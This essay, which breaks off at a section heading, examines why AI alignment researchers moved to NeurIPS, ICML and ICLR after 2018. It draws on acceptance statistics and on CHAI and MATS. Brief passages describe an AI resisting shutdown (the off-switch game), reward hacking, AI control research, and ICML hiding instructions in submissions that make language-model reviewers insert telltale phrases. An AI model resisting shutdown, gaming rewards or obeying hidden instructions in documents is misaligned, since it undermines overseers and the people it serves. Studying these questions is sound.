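# Why alignment researchers turned to machine learning conferences after 2018

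## What moved to machine learning conferences, and four possible reasons

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In the field's early years, most of their work appeared outside academic publishing, as technical reports from small institutes and long posts on discussion sites. After 2018, a growing number submitted papers to the three main peer-reviewed machine learning venues: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). By 2026, about one in twelve papers accepted at ICLR and ICML concerned AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment.

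Alignment researchers could share their work without conferences, because anyone can post a paper online for free and the people who cared most about alignment were already reading one another's posts. A conference paper takes months to prepare, and reviewers reject most of them. Four factors could explain why researchers submitted papers anyway: the requirements of degrees and employers, funders' wish for output that academics can judge, publishing norms inside AI companies, and the arrival of language models on which researchers could test alignment questions.

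### How the conferences work

Machine learning conferences fill the role that journals fill in most sciences, but on a yearly schedule. Abstracts for NeurIPS 2026 were due on May 4, and the meeting opens in Sydney on December 6 and in Atlanta and Paris on December 9. Authors submit papers without their names on them. The organisers assign each paper to several anonymous reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves. The reviewers score the paper and write comments, and the authors reply in a rebuttal. An area chair, a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. More senior chairs keep the decisions consistent across the conference.

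NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each accept about a quarter of submissions. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions to its main track, or 24.5%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, close to 27%. ICLR (2026) reports a rate of 27.4%, but that counts all 19,525 valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew and 779 that the chairs removed for breaking rules. Among the remaining papers, the rate was 39%.

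In explaining their submission policies for 2027, the ICLR chairs describe two separate standards for papers, correctness and significance. Correctness means that the main claims come with convincing evidence. Significance, they say, is entirely subjective and depends on a research community's shared taste. Early alignment work was poorly suited to both standards because it often consisted of arguments about machines that did not exist yet, written for readers who already thought the subject important.

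Each conference hosts dozens of workshops, smaller events on a single theme. NeurIPS (2026) picked 102 of them from 454 valid proposals and lets each run its own call for papers, with a suggested deadline of August 29, almost four months after the main track's. Workshop review is usually lighter, and a workshop paper counts for less in a career than a main-track paper, which is accepted into the conference's full proceedings. Institutions count the two separately. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, announced 88 papers at ICML, 72 from the main track and 16 from workshops.

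Conferences outrank journals in machine learning largely because they are faster. A conference has to decide by a fixed date, while a journal can put a paper through repeated rounds of revision, and a result may be out of date within a year. The NeurIPS Journal Track reflects this ranking. It gives 88 journal-accepted papers a place at the 2026 conference so that more people notice them.

Most authors post their paper as a preprint, usually on the server arXiv, before the reviewers have finished and sometimes before they have begun. A researcher who only wants readers can stop there. Acceptance at a conference adds a mark of quality that people outside the specialty can use, and a chance to present the work to thousands of machine learning researchers.

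### How much alignment work moved

Before 2018, alignment researchers mostly published technical reports, such as those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), preprints, and posts on the discussion site LessWrong, which later gained a more specialised offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a preprint by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, recast the field's worries as five problems for machine learning researchers. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, collected this scattered literature, defining alignment research as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans. It found that the field was growing fast and that its members used many media at once for speed, which made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. Theoretical work tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied work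 to arXiv.

How far the field has moved towards conferences depends on what one counts as part of it. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Riedel and Deibel, uses the strictest definition. It includes a work only if it was motivated by concern about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, and leaves out work that would probably have been written anyway. Its figures show little sign of a rush to peer review in 2019 and 2020 among the people most committed to the subject. Organisations with a safety focus produced 73 technical papers in traditional formats in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Across all organisations, the number fell from 92 to 82, with most of the drop in conference papers. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel had no explanation for the drop that satisfied them, though late reporting of recent papers may account for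 part of it, and perhaps the pandemic for another part.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is at the other extreme. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% over the period, but these were only about 2% of all AI research. The total is so large because ETO defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. This includes work on biased credit scoring, explainable predictions and image classifiers that fail in bad light. ETO also excludes research agendas, and its rules of thumb count against articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might well not qualify. ETO identifies articles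 with a trained classifier, which it says produces false positives. Its count therefore measures a broad academic literature that alignment researchers joined, and can't be used to track the researchers themselves.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) gives a figure in between, counting more than 1,500 preprints with alignment-related keywords in 2024 alone. Keyword counts partly reflect fashion, though. Many authors who had never read a forum post used "alignment" once it had become the ordinary term for training a chatbot to follow instructions.

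The most direct measure comes from the conferences' proceedings. A language model sorted every paper accepted at the three conferences since 2019 by title and abstract, separating AI safety from fairness, general reliability and capabilities. It classified 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019 (0.3%), 48 of 4,998 in 2022 (1.0%), and 744 of 12,249 in 2025 (6.1%). The share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The safety category is broader than alignment, since it includes work on defending models against hostile inputs, and the line between neighbouring categories is blurry.

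The conferences themselves grew over the same years, which would have led to some growth in safety papers but accounts for very little of the rise. ICML drew 5,019 people in 2018, according to its own figures, and 20,456 in person by the opening day of the 2026 meeting. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, the three conferences would have accepted about 41 of them in 2025, but they accepted 744.

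Another problem is that proceedings record accepted papers, not submissions. Alignment researchers may have been submitting all along, and reviewers may have become more willing to accept their work. This can explain only a small part of the rise. If reviewers in 2019 had accepted safety papers at a fifth of the later rate, the change in acceptance rate would explain a fivefold rise, but the actual rise between 2019 and 2025 was more than eightyfold.

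### Old hands and newcomers

The share of a field's researchers who write conference papers can rise because existing members change their habits. It can also rise because newcomers arrive with different habits while existing members carry on much as before, which is called a composition effect. This effect can be large. Suppose that in 2018 a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 submit to conferences. Some years later, 25 of the same 100 submit, and so do 210 of 300 newcomers. The share of submitters has risen from 20% to about 59% (235 of 400). Newcomers account for 210 of the 215 additional submitters, and the share among the original group has risen by only five percentage points, although someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the field had been converted to peer review.

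In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences had a traceable link to an organisation, training programme or funder dedicated to safety, or to one of the big AI companies with safety teams. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, 150 of 954 did. Papers with such a link therefore increased thirtyfold, but those without one rose from 4 to about 800 and accounted for about 85% of the total increase. The tracing misses some affiliations, perhaps a tenth of them. Because it counts papers rather than people, it also cannot distinguish established safety researchers who began submitting to conferences from new recruits at the same institutes. ETO's latest figures, which cover a broader set of articles, show a similar pattern. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors grew by 66%, those with Chinese authors by 365% and those with Indian authors by 1,481%.

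The reasons alignment researchers turned to conferences therefore depend partly on who became an alignment researcher. A doctoral student in machine learning who took up alignment in 2023 was going to write conference papers anyway, so an explanation has to account for why they chose alignment. For someone who had spent years writing forum posts, it has to account for why they moved to conferences. A good explanation treats these choices separately, and the four pressures do not affect them equally.

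### Four pressures and what each would predict

The most familiar reason is degree and hiring requirements. Doctoral students in machine learning need publications to graduate well, and employers use accepted papers to sort applicants whose work they have no time to read. The chairs of ICLR list helping institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power among the purposes of peer review. On this account, alignment researchers submit for the same reason as everybody else, and the shift happened because more of them were students or job-seekers.

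Funders have a related difficulty. A foundation that pays for alignment research, as Open Philanthropy did on a large scale, may be unable to tell a deep forum post from a confused one, and the academics it could ask for advice may decline to read either. Accepted papers are legible output, meaning that outsiders can judge their quality by familiar signs such as peer review, venue and citations. Riedel and Deibel's database is a small example of the resulting pressure to publish papers. They built it partly to help donors assess safety organisations, but left blog posts out of the quantitative analysis because their coverage of them was too haphazard. An institute that did its best thinking on a forum would therefore look unproductive in the charts. Riedel and Deibel warn of this for several organisations, though a donor in a hurry may skip the warnings.

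Inside AI companies, the pressure to publish at conferences came from custom. The laboratories that built safety teams had hired much of their staff from universities, and those people were used to presenting their work in conference papers. A safety researcher's colleagues published, their managers understood publications, and being seen at NeurIPS helped the company recruit. The company could also forbid publication when a result touched on a product.

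The last possible reason is testability, the degree to which an experiment on existing AI systems can settle a question. In 2015, researchers could do little more than reason about whether an AI would deceive its overseers, because no system had enough command of language to try. Once capable language models existed, researchers could set up the situation, run it a thousand times and report how often deception occurred. Such experiments give reviewers the evidence they demand, which a conceptual argument seldom can.

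The table sets out what one should expect to see if each pressure were the main cause.

| Pressure | Who submits | When | On which questions | Where the pressure is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and hiring requirements | Students and people about to look for a post | Before graduation or a job search, in any year | Those that reviewers already recognise as machine learning | People with secure positions stay with preprints and forum posts |
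| Funders' wish for legible output | Grant holders, above all at universities and new institutes | After a grant starts and before its renewal | Those on which outside academics can advise the funder | Groups whose donors read the work themselves publish where they like |
| Company publishing norms | Staff of AI companies | While the employer permits and rewards papers | Those that give away no commercial secrets | Results go to company blogs and reports, or stay internal |
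| Testability | Anyone with access to a capable model | After such models spread, from about 2020 | Those that an experiment can settle | Theory stays on the forums, whoever writes it |

The four pressures are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A student on a foundation's fellowship who spends the summer at an AI company running experiments on a language model is under all four, so that student's paper doesn't show which one mattered. Cases where one pressure is strong and the others are weak, or where one is clearly absent, are more informative than any total count.

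The number of accepted safety papers jumped between 2023 and 2024, after the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This timing fits nearly every explanation, including testability, because ChatGPT also brought in money, students and company safety teams. Kirchner and colleagues found theory on the forum and applied work on arXiv, which is somewhat better evidence for testability. Career pressure could also produce that split, if people who need a publication choose topics that are easier to publish.

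The subjects of the accepted papers give mixed support to the idea that testability helped cause the move. Between 2019 and 2026, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, has the most papers, with 657, while agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners, has 27, as that idea would suggest. But AI control, which tests whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to get round them, has only 9 papers, and the deliberate training of misbehaving models for study has 5, though both are thoroughly experimental. Both are also recent, and some of this work is probably counted under other headings because each paper received a single label. Even so, being testable by experiment does not seem to be enough to bring a line of research into the proceedings.

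Two further motives, persuasion and expert criticism, are not imposed by anyone. A researcher who believes that advanced AI could be dangerous, and that the people building it don't read LessWrong, has a reason to present at the conferences those people attend. Forum commenters also mostly share the author's assumptions, whereas a hostile reviewer may notice that the baseline is too weak or that someone has already proved the theorem. ICLR lists improving papers as one of the main functions of review. Workshops serve both motives fairly well and take less effort than the main track, but employers and funders give more credit for main-track papers. An established researcher who goes to workshops and skips the main track is therefore more likely to want an audience or advice than a credential.

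### What an acceptance is worth after 2025

All of this assumes that acceptance is a sign of quality, which the conferences have found increasingly hard to ensure. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to an official email quoted in *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, a thread on a forum for computer scientists. It received about twice as many in 2026, and the number of experienced reviewers cannot double in a year. NeurIPS had to recruit more first-time area chairs in 2025, and its programme chairs wrote that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming, which is true of much of alignment. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores to end an argument with authors, then staying silent or critical in private.

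AI has made matters worse, because authors can now generate something that looks like a paper without understanding it, and reviewers can generate something that looks like a review. ICLR ran two detectors over more than 75,000 reviews for its 2026 conference and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely machine-written. It also found many submissions citing works that do not exist, and rejected every paper in which human checkers confirmed an invented reference. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed. The chairs reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values and assigned each paper to a new area chair.

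*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that assigned reviewers to one of two policies, a ban on language models or permission for limited help. The assignment was random for some of the papers and reviewers. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, and reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7% longer. These results are less reassuring than they seem because both groups included reviewers who used AI. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted to a use that it forbade. ICML tried to catch violations by hiding instructions in the submitted files that made a language model insert telltale phrases into its review, according to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a first-hand account. Reviewers caught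 this way had their own submissions removed, including one of the 16 papers in that area chair's batch.

The conferences later added rules, some of which affect outsiders. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced penalties for splitting one piece of work into many near-identical papers, and required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for every submission. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, or one if no author on the paper has the record to serve as a reviewer. About a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no such author. The chairs rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a programme committee member among the authors. An independent alignment researcher with good forum posts but no conference record can now submit only one paper a year to ICLR without an established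 co-author.

An acceptance has probably become a less reliable verdict on a particular paper, since every source of noise the chairs describe makes the outcome depend more on who reviewed it. But the NeurIPS chairs judged their 2025 decisions consistent with earlier standards, and the ICLR chairs found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in previous years, even after the leak. ICML's organisers point out that noisy scores also encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of a lucky draw, so submissions can rise even if researchers value acceptance no more than they used to.

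Whatever damage this did came too late to explain a shift that was well under way by 2024, but it does help distinguish the motives from now on. Researchers who came for expert criticism have less reason to stay when the reviewer may be a first-year student or a chatbot. Those who came for the credential have to stay as long as employers and funders keep counting publications, and the chairs of ICLR still describe publication as a signal that many of these institutions use.

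## PhD students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

Doctoral students in machine learning should feel the most pressure from degree and hiring requirements. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has trained such students in alignment since 2016, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it. *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Timelines) dates both the launch and a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy to August of that year. CHAI had about 25 PhD students in 2020, according to Russell's *Progress Report* from that year.

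CHAI has no doctoral programme. On CHAI's *Our People* page, the computer scientist Emma Pierson asks prospective students to apply to Berkeley through the usual process and mention her name. Once admitted, students work in the Berkeley AI Research Lab alongside robotics and computer vision students, with whom they later compete for jobs. If alignment researchers go to machine learning conferences because of academic custom, CHAI's students should have done so from the beginning.

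### What a doctorate rewards

The main formal requirement of an American PhD is a dissertation that a committee of professors approves. Computer science departments seldom require a set number of conference papers, but publishing is customary, and the expectation begins before the degree does. Professors choosing among applicants want evidence that someone can do research, and a published paper is the clearest evidence. Micah Carroll finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley and was first author of a NeurIPS paper in 2019, then stayed at CHAI for a PhD.

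Papers then become chapters of the dissertation, which a committee can approve more easily when reviewers have already accepted them. Rohin Shah's 2020 thesis, on extracting people's preferences from the state of the world, took up the subject of a paper that Shah and colleagues had presented at ICLR in 2019. Summer internships also give students a reason to publish, since company research labs tend to pick students who have published and to expect a paper at the end. Adam Gleave, another CHAI student, worked with Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, and other co-authors on an ICLR 2021 paper about comparing reward functions.

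Publications are the most important factor in getting an academic job, and they also matter for tenure, the permanent post that a professor wins or loses after some years. Tenure decisions depend heavily on letters from outside experts about the candidate's published work.

Two written rules from outside the university reinforce the custom of publishing at conferences. CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, counts faculty papers at selected conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, but not preprints or forum posts. Under US immigration rules, authorship of scholarly articles is one kind of evidence of "extraordinary ability". The articles don't have to be conference papers, but the rule gives foreign students who hope to stay in the country another reason to publish somewhere an official will recognise.

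### Turning a worry into a conference paper

CHAI's early papers show what alignment research had to look like to satisfy reviewers before capable language models existed. Their first author was usually Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student of Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", presented at NeurIPS in 2016, builds on the established problem of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers their goal. The paper turns this into a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot therefore has to learn the human's preferences while helping, and the human has a reason to teach. The best way to teach may differ from the best way to do the task alone, so a robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work can draw the wrong lesson.

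"The Off-Switch Game", which appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, a general AI conference, addresses a worry MIRI researchers had already described, that an AI might resist being switched off. Let *U* be the value to the human of something the robot plans to do. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[*U*] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide. A human who knows *U* will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the other two. The robot's uncertainty about *U* therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. For example, if the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 5.

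If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. Russell conceded in 2020 that a robot that wrongly believes it knows human preferences perfectly can still resist shutdown. He said the paper had taken "a bite out of" the problem. It also let other researchers argue about which of its assumptions hold.

"Inverse Reward Design", at NeurIPS in 2017, deals with instructions that leave something out. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer wanted, using Bayes' rule:

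P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The middle term assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments where they test the robot. If those environments contained no lava, a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could have written the same reward function. A robot that accounts for both possibilities and plans cautiously goes round lava the first time it encounters it.

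Each of the three papers has a definition, a result that a reviewer can check, and a link to an existing literature. None of them needs an AI more capable than those of 2017. This counts against a strong version of the testability explanation, because researchers could get alignment work into the main conferences without language models by studying it in small games and simulated worlds.

### The publication record

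CHAI's *Research* lists the center's publications from 2016 to 2023. The table counts the unique entries under the heading for value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning, which is the closest to alignment in the narrow sense.

| Year | At NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR | At workshops of the three | Preprint only, or no venue given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
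| 2019 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2020 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2023 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The numbers are rough because they include work by affiliates at other universities and leave out papers at robotics conferences, where many CHAI students also publish. The ten papers of 2021 include a competition and three papers from a new NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. The numbers appear to collapse after that year mostly because CHAI often listed a paper when it went online and did not update the entry. For example, CHAI lists a paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues on what reward learning can and cannot identify as a 2022 preprint, but Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) places it at ICML 2023.

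For NeurIPS 2020, Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, lists eight papers in the main track and three at workshops. The main-track papers include one on planning and another on predicting dynamical systems, which have little to do with human preferences. One of the workshop papers, however, is central to CHAI's programme. It argues that a machine should learn what people want while helping them, instead of learning a reward function first and then acting on it. It won a best paper award at its workshop, and CHAI's list records no main-track version.

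Newer work has moved towards the systems other researchers study. At ICML 2023, CHAI students and their collaborators showed that a program could learn to beat superhuman Go-playing AIs with a strategy that, according to Russell, no human would fall for. Others built an online game in which players attack and defend a language model with written prompts. In 2024 CHAI announced a NeurIPS workshop paper on getting an agent to ask a mentor for help when its training has left it with the wrong goal.

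### Careers or converts

Russell gives a different reason, unrelated to degrees. He wrote in 2020 that CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences because its approach had to become the normal one in AI and not stay inside a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". He repeated the passage almost word for word in 2022, and both times added that the papers had probably helped to make AI safety respectable.

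There is no reason to doubt this explanation, but Russell gave it as CHAI's director. He already had a professorship and was writing partly for CHAI's donors, who presumably cared more about influence on the field than about students' job prospects. He wrote more about careers in the rest of the 2020 report, where he introduced former students with their publication and citation counts and their h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Jaime Fernández Fisac and Hadfield-Menell, who were on their way to professorships at Princeton and MIT, had 36 and 33 publications respectively. Shah, who was going to DeepMind, had seven, but Russell added that Shah's figures left out more than 100 issues of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest with over 1,700 subscribers.

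Three people can't establish much, and Shah had switched from programming languages to AI safety only in 2017. But the difference is what one would expect if universities care more than AI companies about the length of a publication list. The usual measures also miss some useful work. Summarising papers for the newsletter didn't raise Shah's h-index, though its team had covered almost 1,500 by then, which must have been useful to a great many people.

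Authorship is a better test of whether career pressure matters. If it does, papers led by students should go to conferences more often than papers led by people who have no degree to finish, since the first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work. CHAI lists six works with Andrew Critch, a research scientist who had worked at MIRI, as first author: a logic article in a journal, a paper at a conference on AI ethics, and four reports or papers posted online. None went to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Between 2018 and 2022, Critch co-authored six papers at those conferences with a more junior colleague as first author. Russell's record is much the same, with books, essays and policy articles as first author and conference papers as senior author alongside students.

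Subject matter partly explains this. Critch's own writing includes a survey of existential risks and a taxonomy of ways that AI could harm society, which conference reviewers would have struggled to judge by their usual standards. Senior computer scientists also tend to publish through their students. But if persuasion had been the only motive, Critch and Russell would have had as much reason as anyone to write conference papers themselves. At CHAI, the same papers seem to have served both the director's wish to win people over and the students' need for publications.

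### What the requirement did to the research

The off-switch paper shows how the need for publishable results can narrow a question. "How do we keep control of a machine cleverer than we are?" becomes "When does a robot with this kind of uncertainty prefer to wait?" A critic could say that this leaves out the hard part. Russell would answer that the smaller question makes its assumptions explicit, so later researchers can relax them one at a time. A companion paper, "Should Robots be Obedient?", relaxed some of them and found that a robot that always obeys can serve people worse than one that sometimes disobeys, because people make mistakes about what they want.

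Peer review could also make researchers state an idea more rigorously. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could cooperate by examining each other, even if each would cooperate only when it expected the other to. The difficulty is an infinite regress, in which each program has to predict the other's prediction of it. According to Russell, the result was hard to state rigorously enough for reviewers. Critch worked out a formal version at MIRI and took it through peer review while at CHAI, and it appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In this case the discipline came from academic review outside machine learning conferences, which did not suit a theorem about provability.

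CHAI's students don't seem to have found the arrangement oppressive. Russell reported that they most valued the informal side of the center, including mentoring from one another, contact with the rest of the Berkeley lab, and the freedom to pursue research for moral reasons. He was writing a progress report, so students with complaints might not have brought them to him. Their behaviour is stronger evidence, because they kept producing work that earned no academic credit. Shah's newsletter went out on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as well as by email, and in December 2020 Daniel Filan, another doctoral student, started a podcast of long interviews about alignment papers. The requirement added conference papers to what these students would have done anyway, without pulling them away from the older community.

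### Why a constant pressure could produce a rise

CHAI was publishing at NeurIPS within months of its launch, and the customs of the PhD were much the same in 2016 as in 2023. The pressure they create can't by itself explain a change, but growth in the number of people under that pressure can, and the number grew in CHAI's first years. Its annual workshop went from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020. Berkeley's admissions committee saw more applicants name CHAI in their statements, and a record six new PhD students joined in the autumn of 2020. Since a doctorate takes five years or more, an intake like that keeps producing papers for years.

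Many of these recruits were already researchers, and CHAI changed the subject of their papers. Shah came from programming languages. Fisac became interested through a course Russell taught in 2016. Dorsa Sadigh, now a professor at Stanford, arrived from another Berkeley lab through a collaboration with Dragan.

CHAI's own growth did not last. It took on eight graduate students in the 18 months to the end of 2021 but only two in the year to April 2023. Its output was roughly steady, at 36 papers a year in the first period (54 in total) and 32 in the second, although the second figure covers only student researchers. The center was always too small to move the totals much. The table contains 28 papers at the three conferences over eight years, while those conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025 alone, so if student careers drove the rise, most of those students were elsewhere.

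Some of CHAI's graduates went on to lead their own research groups. When MIT hired Hadfield-Menell, Russell believed it was the first time a major university had appointed someone whose job talk was about the risks of misaligned AI. Hadfield-Menell started in July 2021 and by the end of 2022 was publishing with students on finding hidden flaws in neural networks, including at a NeurIPS workshop. Andrea Bajcsy took a post at Carnegie Mellon. Each new professor can supervise perhaps a dozen doctoral students over a decade, all of whom will need publications.

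Other groups formed around people with different backgrounds. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, worked with Dan Hendrycks and other students on an ICLR 2021 paper that tested whether language models could predict ordinary moral judgements. David Krueger, whose survey of existential risks with Critch appeared as a preprint in 2020, co-authored a 2022 NeurIPS paper that defined reward hacking mathematically. In reward hacking, an AI scores well on the measure it was given while doing badly at what its designers wanted. Sam Bowman, at New York University, came to alignment from the study of language. None of the three had to introduce a publication requirement, because their students already had one, as did the far more numerous students elsewhere who had no tie to the alignment community.

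CHAI may have helped those students more by example than by training. One of its stated aims was to be open about its concern with extreme risks in its published research, so that others would find it easier to publish papers and write grant proposals on the subject. A student who chose alignment in 2016 risked their career on a topic that reviewers might not recognise. Students still had to publish in 2021, but alignment was a safer choice by then because there were accepted papers to cite and at least one professor had got the job by working on it.

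## MATS fellows and what safety employers look for

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit that has paired newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months at a time since the winter of 2021–22. It awards no degree, so its fellows have no dissertation committee to satisfy, but they usually want a job in alignment afterwards. They would have little reason to go to machine learning conferences if young researchers went only because of PhD customs, but they should behave much like doctoral students if employers also reward papers.

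In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 20% had a PhD and some of the others were working towards one, but 40% had no degree above a bachelor's.

### How the programme works

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026) describes the selection in an unsigned analysis of its application data. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest. For experimental work, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. The top 600 or so applicants chose the mentors they wanted, and each mentor's group ranked its own candidates.

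MATS mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller organisations such as Redwood Research. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take only 80. MATS chose the mentors partly by asking experts which research directions were most promising, so fellows choose from projects that senior people in the field have already approved.

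The main programme is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The next cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027. MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month and give those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. In winter 2023–24 the two milestone assignments were a research plan and a presentation. Papers tend to come later. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which they use to turn their findings into publications, as MATS explained when it reported on the 2024 round. MATS accepted 36 of 50 extension applicants that year, judging them on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and their success in raising their own funding. About 80% of recent applicants got an extension.

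### What fellows publish and where they go

MATS reports that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations, and that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It has supported about 630 researchers, roughly three for every paper, though most papers have several authors.

These figures do not show how many of the papers went to conferences. In the 2024 survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, where alignment researchers had long published, and 45% had written one.

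MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Of the 106 respondents it could match to recent cohorts, about 35 reported a paper at a top-tier conference. These included 20 of the 43 whose last cohort began in 2024 or earlier, and 15 of the 63 whose last cohort began later, who had had less time to publish. Successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the true shares are probably lower. The write-up also gives inconsistent figures for how many respondents work at safety organisations, which is a reason to be cautious about all its numbers.

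A tracker of alumni publications is a better source because it does not depend on survey responses. The table, calculated from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, counts fellows with at least one publication of any kind.

| Programme | Left after the main programme | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
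| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every cohort, fellows who stayed for an extension were more likely to publish. The extra months presumably helped, but MATS gives extensions to the fellows it finds most promising, who might have published more anyway.

MATS's overall results may also partly reflect whom it selects. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety talent programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was one of the more open, but Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without help. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the main aim was to get talented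 people into safety work faster, and that mentors, who volunteer their time, would not accept fellows chosen by lottery. In MATS's own data from two recent cohorts, the best single predictor of whether a fellow would publish was their earlier publication record, which supports the suspicion about selection.

MATS is too small to account for much of the rise in safety papers. Even if all its publications had been papers at the three conferences in 2025 or 2026, they would make up only about an eighth of the safety papers those conferences have accepted in that time.

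### What employers say they want

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, sorts researchers into three types. Connectors come up with new ways of thinking about the problem. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers are competent researchers whose main strength is managing people and projects. Small technical organisations and safety teams at the big AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators. Hardly anyone was looking for more Connectors, though most employers would have made an exception for someone with a strong record of good ideas.

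Papers help an employer recognise an Iterator. According to yams and colleagues, if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality is the better Iterator. They treat both as evidence of speed. Connectors are much harder to spot, and the method with the most support was to have several experts talk to the candidate over a period of weeks.

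MATS did another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. By then, interviewees were most persuaded by a recommendation from someone they trusted who had worked with the candidate, which they considered far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors routinely praise their students. Employers were this selective because they had too few senior people to supervise beginners, and a bad hire wasted that supervision. AI companies mostly filled jobs putting safety measures into commercial models by moving their own engineers across, so a paper would presumably have helped an outsider very little.

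Both reports summarise impressions from anonymous interviews and don't count how many people held each view. MATS also has a stake in the second finding, since a reference from a well-known mentor is one of the main things a fellow gains from the program. But BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives a compatible account. Those employers wanted people who could work independently from the start, and could accept either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as proof.

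### A paper as a signal

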